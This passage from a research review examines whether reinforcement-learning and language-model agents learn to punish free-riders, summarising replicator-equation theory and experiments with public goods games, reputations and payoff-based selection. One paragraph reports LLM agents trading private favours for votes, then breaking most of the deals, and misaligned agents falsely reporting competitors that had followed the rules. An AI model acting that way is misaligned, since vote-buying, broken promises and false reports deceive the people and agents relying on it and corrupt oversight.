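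Evidence on peer sanctions against officials is nearly as limited. The hybrid punishers fine agents who pay bribes, not enforcers who take them. The closest support comes from the village institutions that Ostrom studied, where members could quickly replace a bad monitor. Dismissal by a group avoids a problem with individual sanctions, since an enforcer who can fine agents can easily retaliate against a single critic.

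## Do reinforcement-learning agents learn to enforce rules?

Agents in the evolutionary models copy others who earn more, whereas an agent trained by reinforcement learning becomes more likely to repeat whichever of its own actions brought the most reward. As one action becomes more likely, the others become less likely, much as a strategy that spreads through a population displaces other strategies.

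### Selection inside a single agent

In the replicator equation, a strategy's share $x_i$ changes at the rate $x_i(\pi_i-\bar{\pi})$, where $\pi_i$ is the strategy's payoff and $\bar{\pi}$ is the population's average payoff. Puelma Touzel (2026) explains in *The fitness landscape of social norms in social dilemmas* that the imitation rule from the earlier models reduces to this equation when payoffs influence copying only weakly.

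In 1997 the economists Tilman Börgers and Rajiv Sarin showed that a simple learning rule leads to the same equation. An agent chooses action *i* with probability $x_i$ and receives a payoff $u_i$ between 0 and 1. It then raises $x_i$ by $u_i(1-x_i)$ and shrinks the probability of every other action by the fraction $u_i$. Action *i* therefore gains when the agent chooses it and loses when the agent chooses something else. Averaged over the agent's choices, the change is

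$$x_iu_i(1-x_i)-x_i\sum_{j\neq i}x_ju_j = x_i(u_i-\bar{u}),$$

which is the replicator equation with probabilities in place of population shares. Börgers and Sarin proved that if each step is small, the agent's actual path stays close to the equation over any fixed period. In the very long run the two can part, because the learner eventually settles on one action even where the equation would cycle.

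Suppose a contributor in the five-agent game learns in this way whether to fine a free-rider that never reforms. The contributor's payoff is 1.1 if it fines and 1.4 if it doesn't. With payoffs scaled down to a tenth, an agent that starts by fining half the time fines only about 5% of the time after 100 rounds. If the free-rider disappears, both choices give the same payoff, and the probability of fining drifts at random, as the share of punishers does in a population without free-riders.

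But a learner compares the payoffs of its own actions and ignores how its payoff compares with its neighbours'. This removes one motive for antisocial punishment, because a free-rider that fines a contributor earns less and gets no reward for increasing its lead over the contributor.

### What deep learning changes

In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network computes the action from what the agent observes. Each reward adjusts the whole network, so an adjustment made in one situation also changes behaviour in similar ones. Punishing may also take skill. In a virtual world, an agent has to notice an offence, chase the offender and aim, and it gives up other rewards while it does so.

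In *Bottom-Up Reputation Promotes Cooperation with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Ren, Li and colleagues placed 400 agents on a grid, where each played a two-player cooperation game with its four neighbours. The results differed clearly from those of evolutionary grid models based on copying, in which contributors can survive by forming clusters. The learning agents, trained only on their own game payoffs, cooperated less than a quarter of the time in the prisoner's dilemma, even when being exploited was no worse than mutual defection. A likely reason is that an imitator surrounded by cooperators has no defector to copy, while a learner in the same place can try defecting and discover that it yields a higher payoff.

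Deep learners also count future rewards, which gives them a reason to punish that imitators lack. Suppose a single fine turns a free-rider into a lasting contributor. The punisher loses 0.3 once, then gains 0.6 from the extra contribution in every later round. If the agent values each round at a fraction δ of the one before, fining is worthwhile when 0.6δ/(1 − δ) exceeds 0.3, which only requires δ to be greater than one third.

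In practice, the offender is usually learning too, and one fine barely changes its network. Most of the improvement in its behavior comes in later training episodes, but standard algorithms credit an action only with rewards from the same episode. Even within an episode, a reward 1,000 time steps away counts for only 0.004% of its value when δ is 0.99 per step, a common setting. The punisher's loss is immediate, and its training mostly fails to connect the fine with the later benefit, so designers have usually added a reward for punishing.

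### Paying agents to punish

The best-known experiment is in *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2022). Each population has 12 agents, which start with random behaviour and see the world only as coloured pixels. Eight at a time spend 1,000 steps in a field with plenty of berries. A berry is worth 4 points, but one type is poisonous. Starting 100 steps after eating one of that type, an agent gets only 1 point per berry. The delay makes it hard to learn which type of berry caused the loss.

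Agents can also fire a beam that takes 35 points from the target and 20 from whoever fires it. One version of the game has no rules. In another, eating the poisonous berry marks an agent by changing the colour the others see, and anyone who hits a marked agent receives 35 points, for a net gain of 15. A third version also marks agents for eating one harmless berry, and Köster and colleagues call the rule against eating it a "silly rule".

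Agents learned to avoid the poison under either set of rules, but never without rules. Once they had learned, the group's total reward was higher than without rules, even after subtracting what punishment destroyed. Surprisingly, the pointless rule temporarily helped. When the researchers divided training into ten periods, populations with both rules earned significantly more in the fourth and fifth than populations with only the useful rule, but this advantage had disappeared by the later periods.

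The order in which agents learned explains why the extra rule helped. They first stopped hitting unmarked agents, then got better at hitting marked ones, and then began to avoid the forbidden berries. Chasing and hitting an offender takes the same skill whatever the offence, so the extra rule gave agents more practice at it. Agents have to learn to avoid a berry separately for each rule, and they learn this more easily when punishment follows quickly and reliably. Among the 15 populations with only the useful rule, those that punished more in the first fifth of training spent much less time poisoned in the second fifth (a correlation of −0.79).

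Köster and colleagues also placed single agents in an empty room with one berry or one marked agent. Agents from populations with the extra rule were quicker to punish the marked agent and better at avoiding the poisonous berry. These results support the explanation because they show what each agent had learned, without interference from the others.

The designers supplied the rules, an infallible mark on every offender and a bounty for punishing. Without the bounty, an agent that punished would always lose 20 points and gain nothing. Berries are so plentiful that no agent gains when another avoids the poison, so there is no shared benefit to protect. Köster and colleagues acknowledge that they "have not shown proof that punishment will evolve".

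Whether selection would keep these enforcers depends on what the bounty represents, which the experiment doesn't specify. If punishers receive the offender's points, as Spanish irrigation guards kept a share of the fines, they earn more by punishing and selection favours them. If the bounty stands for an inner satisfaction, selection on berries collected would favour agents that don't feel it. Köster and colleagues also conjecture that if agents were marked for ignoring an offence, others would learn to punish them too, but didn't test this second-order punishment.

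### Learning what the group disapproves of

In the berry experiment, what counted as an offence was built into the environment. In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021), it emerges from the agents' own behaviour. In one game, 16 agents tend a field of red, green and blue berries. Berries of a given colour grow faster the more of the field that colour covers, so the group does best by agreeing on one colour. But half of the agents get 2 points for red berries and 1 for the others, the other half get 2 for green and 1 for the others, and all of them would rather eat than replant. In the other game, agents must agree on which of two kinds of pollution to clean up so that apples can grow.

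Agents punish with a beam that freezes its target for 25 steps. A second hit within 50 steps takes 10 points from the target and removes it for another 25 steps. Agents can also use the beam selfishly, because freezing a rival leaves more berries for the agent that fired.

All agents can see a public record of every opportunity to punish and whether anyone took it. Each agent uses this record to train a classifier, a network that predicts whether the group would punish the behaviour in view. In the berry game, an agent receives an extra 0.2 points for punishing when its classifier predicts punishment, and loses 0.4 for punishing when it doesn't. In the cleaning game, where an apple is worth 1 point, the amounts are 1 and 2.

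Groups of these agents agreed on a colour or a kind of pollution more often than ordinary learners did, and they earned more. The earnings compared include losses from being punished but exclude the extra points. These agents fired about as often as ordinary learners in the berry game and more often in the cleaning game, so the improvement came from whom they hit. They became more likely to hit those who planted nothing or the wrong colour.

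The agents did not always agree on a good colour. If they happened to plant blue berries early on and punish those who didn't plant, their classifiers learned to approve of blue, and the group stayed with it. A blue berry gives every agent 1 point, while a red or green one gives an average of 1.5. This parallels, in learning agents, Boyd and Richerson's result that punishment can stabilise almost any rule.

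The norms also depended on freezing the classifiers at a fixed point in training. When Vinitsky and colleagues let the classifiers keep learning in the cleaning game, the group's earnings rose sharply and then quickly fell. One possible explanation is that cooperation spread before agents had stopped firing at random, so the classifiers learned to associate cooperation with punishment. Another is that once an offence disappeared, the classifiers received no more examples of it and stopped predicting the group's disapproval. Axelrod's simulated norm collapsed in a similar way, because vengefulness drifted when there was hardly anything to punish. Freezing the classifiers prevents this collapse, but it also stops agents from updating what they regard as an offence.

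Agents without the built-in reward still fired the beam, but they were worse at using it to support a common project. The reward works like the conformity in Henrich and Boyd's model, which keeps people punishing even though punishing slightly lowers their payoff. If developers copied whichever agents collected the most berries, an agent without this motive could benefit from a field that others spent time protecting. The experiment doesn't include such an agent among enforcers, so it shows that a motive to conform can produce norms but not that the motive would survive selection.

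### Can newcomers learn from being punished?

Enforcement deters only agents that can work out why they are being punished. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this by placing a newcomer in a community of scripted agents that enforces one of 50 arbitrary rules, such as which door to use or what shape a queue must take. The newcomer has errands to complete, and anyone who breaks the rule immediately receives a public mark and a penalty.

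Li and colleagues trained standard deep reinforcement learners from scratch for a million steps, separately for each rule. The agents completed their errands without a violation in only 8.0% or 12.7% of tests, depending on the type of network, and in 2.0% when the room layout was new. They did best with rules about off-limits places and never succeeded with rules about queues. The best language model succeeded in 55.3% of tests in a familiar layout after only 200 steps of experience.

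One of the two networks completed all the errands when there were no penalties for violations and collisions, but only 10.7% of them when there were. The penalties seem to have discouraged the agent from doing the errands instead of teaching it to do them properly. Longer training might help, since Köster and colleagues trained their populations for about a thousand times as many steps. However, Li and colleagues scripted all the enforcement, so their results concern only whether agents learn to comply.

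### Punishing for one's own benefit

Sanctions may be easier to sustain if the agents that impose them gain from the result. In *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation* (2023), Dasgupta and Musolesi compared direct punishment, in which the victim of a defection punishes the defector, with third-party punishment, in which a bystander does. They gave each agent up to three networks, one for each ability it had to learn.

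Direct punishment increased cooperation, and increased it further when agents could also choose partners and see reputations. Third-party punishment led to more cooperation than direct punishment, and the two together produced the most cooperation in the fewest episodes. But populations with direct punishment ended up with the highest total reward, so the most cooperative populations were not the best off, as was also true in the experiments with people.

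The designers gave agents the opportunity to punish and, in some versions, reputations and a choice of partners. Direct punishment needs less of this support, because a victim that meets the offender again benefits if the offender has reformed. A bystander may never meet the offender, so it gains only if punishing improves its own reputation or brings it better partners.

Yaman and colleagues studied a different kind of free-riding in *The emergence of division of labor through decentralized social sanctioning* (2022). Some of the roles that their groups need bring less reward than others. Each self-interested learner would rather leave these roles to others, but the group fails if nobody takes them. Sanctions among the agents solved this problem by shifting reward from the attractive roles to the necessary ones, so the agents learned to fill them all. Such sanctions would have the best chance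 of lasting where an unfilled role hurts each agent more than sanctioning does, though every agent would still prefer that others did the sanctioning.

### Ratings as sanctions

The grid experiment by Ren and colleagues replaces the beam with a bad reputation. After each round, an agent rates its four neighbours between 0 and 1, and each agent's reputation *P* is a running average of the ratings it receives. The agent then trains on the reward

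$$\beta r+P(1-\beta)r,$$

where *r* is what it earned in the game and β is a fixed weight. A perfect reputation leaves the reward unchanged, and a reputation of 0 cuts it to β*r*.

In one example of a prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators earn 1 each and a defector earns 1.3 from a cooperator. With four cooperating neighbours, a defector therefore earns 5.2 and a cooperator earns 4. If β is 0.5, a defector with a reputation of 0 trains on a reward of 2.6 and a cooperator with a reputation of 0.75 trains on 3.5, so training reinforces cooperation instead of defection.

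Each agent learns to give whatever ratings lead its neighbours to treat it better, with a small penalty for disagreeing with others' ratings. Nobody tells the agents what deserves a good rating. Because the benefit of a sanction arrives only after the offender has learned from it, Ren and colleagues first let the neighbours update their behaviour and then judge the ratings by what happens next.

The next table compares these agents with two other kinds. One kind has no reputations, and the other can see reputations but trains only on what it earns in the game. In the snowdrift game, cooperating is the better reply to a defector, and in the stag hunt it is the better reply to a cooperator. Each pair of numbers gives the share of agents cooperating after training, first in a mild version of the game and then in a harsher one.

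| Game | No reputations | Reputations visible | Reputations also change the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.95 / 0.00 | 1.00 / 0.98 |
| Snowdrift | 0.50 / 0.49 | 0.99 / 0.98 | 1.00 / 0.99 |
| Stag hunt | 0.10 / 0.28 | 0.98 / 0.99 | 1.00 / 1.00 |

Visible reputations are enough for cooperation in five of the six cases, presumably because agents can treat neighbours with a bad record differently. In the harsher prisoner's dilemma, cooperation disappears unless the designers also build reputation into the reward. This case most resembles the public goods problem, where an agent does better by withholding its contribution whatever others do.

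Rating others doesn't reduce the rater's game payoff, so second-order free-riding is less of a problem here than with fines. But a bad reputation also leaves the defector's game payoff unchanged and affects only the reward the defector trains on. If selection acted on game payoffs, the defector with 5.2 would still beat the cooperator with 4, and agents that ignored their reputations would spread. On a platform where ratings decided who got work, a bad rating would reduce earnings, and selection would then favour agents that responded to their ratings.

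### Rules that need no punishers

Some rules last without enforcement because each agent does best by following them while others do. Puelma Touzel analyses one such rule with the replicator equation, building on a theory by Bryce Morsky and Erol Akçay. In the model, two drivers approach a crossing. If both stop, each gets a payoff of 3. If only one goes, that driver gets 3.5 and the other gets 1. If both go, they crash and each gets 0. Each driver receives a signal to stop or go, and the two never receive "go" together.

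Suppose the signal shows "stop" to both drivers half of the time. A driver who sees "stop" then knows there is a two in three chance that the other driver sees it too. Stopping and going both yield 2.33 on average, so the driver has no reason to disobey. Drivers who follow the signal average 2.63, compared with 2.33 in the best equilibrium without it. A population that starts from a random mixture of strategies nearly always ends up following the signal. If the signal shows "stop" to both drivers less often, many starting points lead to the opposite convention, where everyone goes on "stop" and stops on "go".

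This mechanism can't replace sanctions in the public goods game. An agent there gains 0.4 by withholding its contribution whatever the others do, so contributing is never its best choice, whatever signal it receives. Puelma Touzel's model also includes no sanctions or trained agents, so it shows which conventions selection could favour but not whether deep learners would find them.

Designers can also change the goals that agents are trained on. In *Why Study Emergent Behavior When You Can Regulate It?*, Caftory, Zemach and colleagues (2026) trained agents to harvest apples that grow back more slowly when few are left. Agents could temporarily remove each other from the game, but the researchers didn't rely on this to prevent overharvesting. They scored whole episodes on goals such as sustainability, equality or peace, and trained a shared network to predict from an agent's own view which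 actions lead to high scores. The agents then learned from these predictions instead of from the apples they ate.

In this one environment, the method produced more restraint than training agents to collect apples. But selecting agents by how many apples they collected would push them to abandon that restraint. One of the goals, peace, could also work against enforcement, because its measure falls whenever an agent is removed, even for overharvesting.

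*Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan, 2024) describes agents designed to obey whatever rules the group has, so they only need to discover them. An agent starts with 68 possible rules about apples, territory and cleaning a polluted river. It assumes that everyone shares the same rules, and looks for behaviour that self-interest wouldn't explain. Suppose a selfish agent would take an apple from a neighbour's land 80% of the time, and a rule-follower 10% of the time. If an agent initially gave a rule against taking these apples a 5% probability, seeing others pass up four of them would raise that probability to 96%.

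Newcomers learned most of the rules within 300 steps, while agents that learn from sanctions by trial and error need millions. When the experienced agents followed five rules, newcomers learned 83% of them, but about two-thirds of the rules they adopted were ones the experienced agents didn't follow. Groups that started with no shared rules converged on some, many of which served no purpose.

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan then replaced the members one by one. Each newcomer had to learn the rules from the remaining members. Prohibitions survived even when agents lived for only 50 steps, but obligations, such as a cleaner's duty to clean the river, were often lost even when agents lived for 600. Each obligation applied to only two of the six agents, so newcomers had few examples to learn from. Every ten steps, agents also reconsidered which uncertain rules to follow, and they often abandoned a duty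 halfway through.

The agents kept these rules without sanctions because the designers built in a dislike of breaking any rule the agents believed in. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan note that sanctions matter when designers can't control what agents want, and suggest that a group could then have a rule obliging members to punish offenders. But members would see that obligation carried out only when somebody offended, so newcomers to a well-behaved group could learn every prohibition without ever learning that they were supposed to enforce them.

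## How do language-model agents use sanctions when they have them?

The learners in the previous section began with random behaviour. Language models start with tendencies from human text and later training, so language-model agents may contribute, reward or punish from the first round, and selection would start from that behaviour. The experiments in this section did not select among agents by copying those that earned more or removing those that earned less. Each model also stayed the same throughout, so agents could change their behaviour only by reading about earlier rounds.

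### Choosing an institution with sanctions

In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave language models the same choice between institutions that Gürerk and colleagues had given people. Seven agents played 15 rounds. As in the original, the pot grew by 60%, and each token spent on sanctions either gave another member 1 token or took away 3. Agents saw their own last five rounds and anonymous records of everyone else's, but couldn't talk. The prompt included the rules but no goal.

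The benchmarks are again 52 tokens a round for full contributions and 40 for none.

| | Average contribution (of 20) | Chose sanctions | Punishments per reward | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 18.3 | 92.9% | 1.66 | – |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0.06 | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 58.9% | 0.50 | 41.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98.5% | 0.05 | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5% | 0.00 | 48.1 |
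| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 70.5% | 0.88 | 37.0 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 100% | 0.71 | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 42.9% | 0.22 | 43.7 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 47.6% | 0.08 | 43.5 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28.0% | 0.60 | 39.8 |

The models whose names begin with "o" are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Free-riding here means giving 5 tokens or fewer. The four conventional models never free-rode and contributed more than the reasoning models. The o1-mini agents free-rode 69% of the time, and their contributions eventually fell to zero. At low and medium effort, o3-mini stayed near 10 tokens regardless of what happened, while o1-preview and high-effort o3-mini switched between contributing and free-riding.

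The human figures are not quite comparable with the agents', because the 18.3 covers only people in the sanctioning institution and the 92.9% is the share of people who chose it in the last round. Most people avoided the institution at first, whereas the Llama agents turned it down in 2 of 525 choices, so the agents can't have learned from experience that sanctions are beneficial.

People punished more than they rewarded, while every model rewarded more than it punished. The conventional models had no free-riders to punish, so this doesn't show that they would leave one unpunished.

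Rewards also have a second-order free-rider problem, and it gets worse as cooperation improves. At their average contribution, Llama agents would have earned 51.2 tokens a round without punishment, but they earned 4.4 less. Each punishment token destroys 4, so each agent used about one per round, and the table's ratio of reward to punishment tokens then implies about 18 reward tokens. An agent that kept contributing but stopped rewarding would save those 18 tokens, while the other six members of its group would each receive 3 fewer. A rewarder's disadvantage is largest when everyone has earned a reward, whereas a punisher's shrinks as free-riders disappear. Payoff-driven selection should therefore eliminate rewarding quickly.

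Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues ran each model only five times, except o1-preview and high-effort o3-mini, which they ran once. They collected the data in early 2025, and developers have since replaced all of these models.

### When punishment doesn't raise contributions

Two later studies compared the same models with and without punishment. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) had six sizes of Qwen 2.5 play the four-player, ten-round game of Herrmann and colleagues. A punisher again gave up 1 token to make another player lose 3.

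| Model size (billions of parameters) | Final contribution without punishment | Final contribution with punishment | Extra punishment for each token the target contributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9.8 | 9.5 | 0.07 |
| 1.5 | 13.0 | 10.8 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 11.5 | 9.1 | −0.01 |
| 7 | 15.6 | 13.6 | 0.54 |
| 14 | 12.5 | 10.3 | 0.41 |
| 32 | 8.0 | 7.5 | −0.25 |
| People | 3.0 | 15.2 | – |

Punishment raised people's final contributions by about 12 tokens but slightly lowered agents' final contributions at every size. At three sizes, agents punished high contributors more than low ones. Revenge doesn't explain this, because agents that had just been punished were hardly more likely to punish in the next round, and at two of the three sizes agents already targeted high contributors in the first round.

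Teo treats the targeting result as provisional because it changed direction between model sizes and shifted with the wording of the prompt. The software that read the agents' answers also recorded a zero whenever it couldn't find a number, so agents may have punished more than the data show. The small drop in contributions is also uncertain, because when Teo called the same sanction a "fee", the 7-billion-parameter model's contributions ended at 16.0, slightly higher than without punishment. So there is stronger evidence that punishment failed to help than that it did harm.

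In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, Bin Tareaf (2026) tested twelve models with downloadable weights in a similar game. The option to punish lowered final contributions in four of the nine models with enough data, in one case by about half of the amount agents could give. Contributions fell most in the models that spent the most on punishment. Two models never punished, and their contributions didn't change.

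These models had much less to gain from punishment than people do. Human contributions usually decline without it, but seven of the eleven models ended the game contributing more than at the start. In the last round, four gave at least 97% of what they had, which punishment could hardly raise. The experiment shows that agents often punish when there is little free-riding to deter, but not whether their fines would reform a population of free-riders.

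Agents may also use whatever the prompt offers. Those studied by Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues could reward or punish, and they mostly rewarded. In Bin Tareaf's game, agents could only punish, and the median model did so in 97% of runs. By contrast, the groups that wrote their own rules in Niranjani and colleagues' study never proposed paying to punish, and left penalties to the simulation or an overseer.

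### Giving one agent the power to punish

Seyedin, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker*, put a manager in charge of sanctions. Five agents played 20 rounds with 20 tokens each, and the pot again grew by 60%. The manager saw every contribution and could spend up to 10 tokens on fines and 10 on rewards, all out of its own payoff. Each token spent on a fine took 3 tokens from an agent, and each token spent on a reward gave an agent 3. The manager got back only 0.32 of each token contributed, so a one-token fine had to raise contributions by more than 3 tokens before the manager broke even.

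In the best-known result, Grok 3 agents contributed something in 16% of cases without a manager and in 100% with one. But the groups with managers could also exchange messages, while the comparison groups could not. In a separate experiment with messages but no manager, Grok contributed in 95% of cases and Qwen Plus in 62%. Qwen contributed in 56% to 76% of cases with a manager, so the manager may have added little. The results were also noisy. Gemini 2.5 Flash contributed in 96% of cases in one experiment without messages or a manager, and in 55.5% in another with the same set-up.

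Groups that mixed different models give better evidence, because their agents could send messages whether or not there was a manager. Removing the manager lowered the share of agents contributing by 9 to 19.5 percentage points in every mix that included Qwen, the most persistent free-rider, and by only 0.5 points in the mix without Qwen. However, an agent counted as contributing even if it gave only one token.

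Agents that contributed as ordinary players didn't always enforce well as managers. Grok usually free-rode as a player, but the groups it managed did nearly as well as the best groups, which Claude Sonnet 4.5 managed. GPT-4o almost always contributed but rarely used its powers as manager, and its groups ranked fifth of six. Selecting agents for their contributions might therefore not produce agents that enforce.

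The agents also did little to keep managers in check. They voted every five rounds, but single-model groups never replaced their first manager, and mixed groups did so in only 4 of 48 elections. When the job paid 5 tokens a round, agents from five of the six models privately offered favours for votes, compared with two models when it was unpaid. Agents broke most of the deals that Seyedin and colleagues could trace. Agents who hold no office can abuse sanctions too. Ye and Steinhardt found that misaligned agents reported competitors that had followed the rules.

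Seyedin and colleagues ran each set-up only five times and give no estimates of the variation between runs. They also told every agent to maximise its own earnings, so the vote-trading partly reflects that instruction.

### Cooperation without a norm

Agents that all contribute may not be following a norm, and so may have no reason to enforce one. Muralidharan, Kwak and An (2026), in *Behavior is Not Enough*, distinguish empirical expectations (what an agent thinks others will do) from normative ones (what it thinks they ought to do). A social norm needs both. Imitation or self-interest can produce the same contributions without any shared view of what agents ought to do.

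The experiment used four small models. Twelve agents played in groups of four for 20 rounds, with 10 tokens each. In some conditions, the researchers privately asked agents after each round what contribution was typical and what was acceptable, then showed them their own answers in the next round. This alone raised contributions by 0.6 to 1.4 tokens, so measuring expectations helped to create the behaviour being studied. Agents came to agree on both questions, but more closely on what was typical.

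In other conditions, agents rated each other, and their ratings affected who played with whom. The agents could identify free-riders and rated them worse, but this mild sanction barely raised the free-riders' next contributions. When groups could also talk, low contributors made a further increase nearly six times as large. Muralidharan and colleagues warn that the answers depend on the prompt and aren't direct evidence of what a model represents internally.

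*In Search of Machine Normativity* proposes a test that doesn't require asking agents about their beliefs. Researchers remove the agents' means of rewarding or punishing one another and see whether the behaviour disappears. Most of the models studied by Teo and Bin Tareaf contributed at least as much without punishment, so punishment wasn't sustaining their contributions. The paper suggests that models can reproduce a pattern that human communities once enforced, without enforcing it themselves.

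### Where the behaviour comes from

Models that use sanctions as people do may be recalling public goods experiments, which are famous and may have appeared in their training data. Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, raised this problem for a different game, in which models appeared to invent shared conventions. They showed the rules to 14 models and asked what the game resembled. Most identified it as a coordination game and gave the best move, and many could predict how it would end. Recognising a game doesn't prove that a model plays from memory, but it means we can't conclude from human-like behaviour alone that agents worked out a strategy themselves.

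Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' prompt named the "public goods game", which may have helped the models recall the original experiment. Such recall could explain why Llama agents chose sanctions immediately, since people did well under them in that experiment. It doesn't explain why the agents then mostly rewarded, when people had mostly punished. Bin Tareaf's results suggest that recall is patchy. Eight of eleven models matched human contribution levels in the first round, but none did in the last.

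Bin Tareaf also changed the payoffs of familiar games so that the well-known behaviour was no longer the best choice. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split 100 points, and both normally get nothing if the other refuses. In the altered version, an agent that refused got 40 points, so it should have refused any lower offer. Only one of twelve models did so reliably, and it was the only one trained for reasoning. Qwen3-32B refused offers up to 30 but accepted 33 and 37, a cutoff close to the one people use in the original game. Most of the others followed neither the payoffs nor the human pattern.

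Training towards agreeableness is another possible explanation. In Teo's experiment, models trained to follow instructions made higher opening contributions than the same models without that training, and no other setting had a larger effect on those contributions. Agreeableness would also fit a preference for rewards, but it doesn't fit agents that punish in nearly every run or single out generous members for punishment. Instruction training also doesn't always make models more accommodating. *In Search of Machine Normativity* describes an experiment in which it made them less likely to adopt a majority's wrong answer.

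Payoff calculation explains the reasoning models better. One o1-mini agent wrote that contributing nothing would maximise its payoff in an institution without sanctions, which is correct for a single round. A Llama agent argued that contributing 20 tokens would raise the project's earnings and therefore its own. But in a group of seven, each token returns only 0.23 to the agent that gives it, so contributing raises that agent's earnings only if it attracts enough rewards or encourages others to give. Yet the o1-mini agents earned an average of 39.8 tokens a round, slightly less than if nobody had contributed or punished.

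Prompt wording can matter more than any of these. In Bin Tareaf's two-player cooperation game, swapping the order in which the prompt listed the two actions lowered Qwen3-14B's cooperation by 58 percentage points. Asking Qwen3-8B to reason step by step lowered its cooperation by 99 points. When Teo gave the same sanction four different names, the 14-billion-parameter model's final contribution ranged from 5.9 to 10.7 tokens, and gentler names had no consistent advantage. But Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues found that Llama and o1-mini kept their contrasting patterns when the prompt told the game as a story, so some differences between models survive rewording.

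If wording has this much influence, copying successful agents may mean copying phrases in their prompts, and a small edit to those phrases could change how a whole population punishes.

### Newer models

The claim that reasoning models free-ride has held up only partly. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro, in 38 games. Cooperation ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6, and a model's developer predicted its cooperation rate better than its reasoning ability did. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 39.3% of the time with extended reasoning and 39.8% without it. Extended reasoning lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's cooperation only from 28.5% to 26.5%.

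Newer models were sometimes more cooperative than older ones and sometimes less. Among OpenAI's small models, cooperation fell from 50.3% in GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% in GPT-5 Nano, though the larger GPT-5.4 reached 48.4%. Cooperation in Google's Flash models rose from 8.3% to 56.8%. These comparisons are rough because nine of the larger models played only against fixed strategies, once in each condition, while the others also played one another.

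Many of the newer models respond to free-riding, at least in pairs. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 92.8% of the time after its partner had cooperated and 4.5% of the time after its partner had defected. An agent loses nothing by withdrawing cooperation as a sanction, but in a larger group this also hurts members who contributed.

Some models also seem to anticipate such retaliation. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time up to the ninth of ten rounds but never in the tenth, when its partner could no longer retaliate. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 57% of the time in the last round. A credible fine might therefore deter agents like Gemini 3 Pro and may be less necessary for agents like Claude Opus 4.6. Affonso didn't let agents choose or fund a sanctioning institution, so the results don't show whether either model would pay to maintain one.

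## What happens when populations of language-model agents are selected by payoff?

Several research teams have used payoffs to determine which language-model agents stay in a population and which ones newcomers imitate. Newcomers usually inherit text, such as a prompt or a written strategy, which a language model often rewrites for each of them. The rewriting can shift behaviour in one direction regardless of which behaviour earns the highest payoff. A trait can therefore spread because it raises an agent's payoff (selection), by chance (drift), or because the rewriting favours it.

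### Telling selection from drift and rewriting

*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) shows how large the other two effects can be. The agents were 20 copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6 that differed only in their prompts. Each answered one arithmetic question a round for 25 rounds and earned 100 units per answer. One market fined agents 500 units for a wrong answer. Another had no fine for mistakes but charged 1 unit for every token (a word or part of a word) that an agent wrote. Bankrupt agents left, and each newcomer received a rewritten copy of a prompt from one of the five most profitable agents. Neither the agents nor the model that rewrote the prompts had access to the market's payoff rules.

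A third, neutral version had no payments. Each round, two randomly chosen agents left, and newcomers received rewritten copies of randomly chosen prompts.

| Average of ten runs | Fines for wrong answers | Charge per token | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, round 1 | 37% | 37% | 38% |
| Correct answers, round 25 | 94% | 10% | 67% |
| Tokens per answer, round 25 | 443 | 160 | 383 |
| Original prompts with surviving descendants, out of 20 | 5.1 | 1.3 | 6.7 |
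| Population descended from the most successful original prompt | 47% | 93% | 32% |

Accuracy rose by 29 percentage points in the neutral control, about half the rise in the market that fined wrong answers. With only ten runs, the neutral rise could be chance (*p* = 0.12), but it may mean that rewriting prompts, rather than selection, caused part of the rise in the market with fines. The control may also exaggerate the effect of rewriting, because it went through about 48 new prompts per run, compared with about 19 in the market with fines. Final accuracy was 94% in the market with fines and 67% in the control, a statistically significant difference, so selection did have an effect.

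The last two rows show drift. Without selection, two thirds of the original prompts died out, and the descendants of a single prompt made up a third of the population. A strategy that spreads this far in a single run may therefore have no advantage.

The charge per token also ruined accuracy, because agents that wrote less made more mistakes and the market did not reward accuracy. Sanctions might disappear in the same way if working out whom to punish takes extra tokens.

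### A giving game with fines

The best-known experiment on selection among language-model agents, *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024), has no neutral version. Each of 12 agents starts with 10 units. In each of 12 rounds, half of the agents can give some of their units to a partner, who receives twice the amount given. No two agents meet twice, but a donor sees how much its partner last gave and to whom, how much that recipient had given before, and so on for up to three steps.

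Agents inherit one-sentence strategies, and the richer half of each generation survives to advise the newcomers, as described earlier. Vallinder and Hughes ran this process five times for each of three models from 2024, with ten generations per run.

Without fines, giving increased over the generations among Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents, changed little among Gemini 1.5 Flash agents and declined among GPT-4o agents. Even with Claude, cooperation developed in only three of the five runs. Agents in those three runs gave away 50% to 54% of their units in the first generation, compared with 44% and 47% in the other two. Vallinder and Hughes suspect that cooperation can't develop if initial generosity is below some threshold.

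Donors can already sanction a stingy partner by giving it less. They keep more for themselves by doing so, which means they need no extra reward for enforcing the norm. But an onlooker may mistake a justified refusal for free-riding. Seeing further back in a partner's history helps to tell the two apart. When donors could see only one step back, the rise in cooperation was smaller with Claude and disappeared with Gemini.

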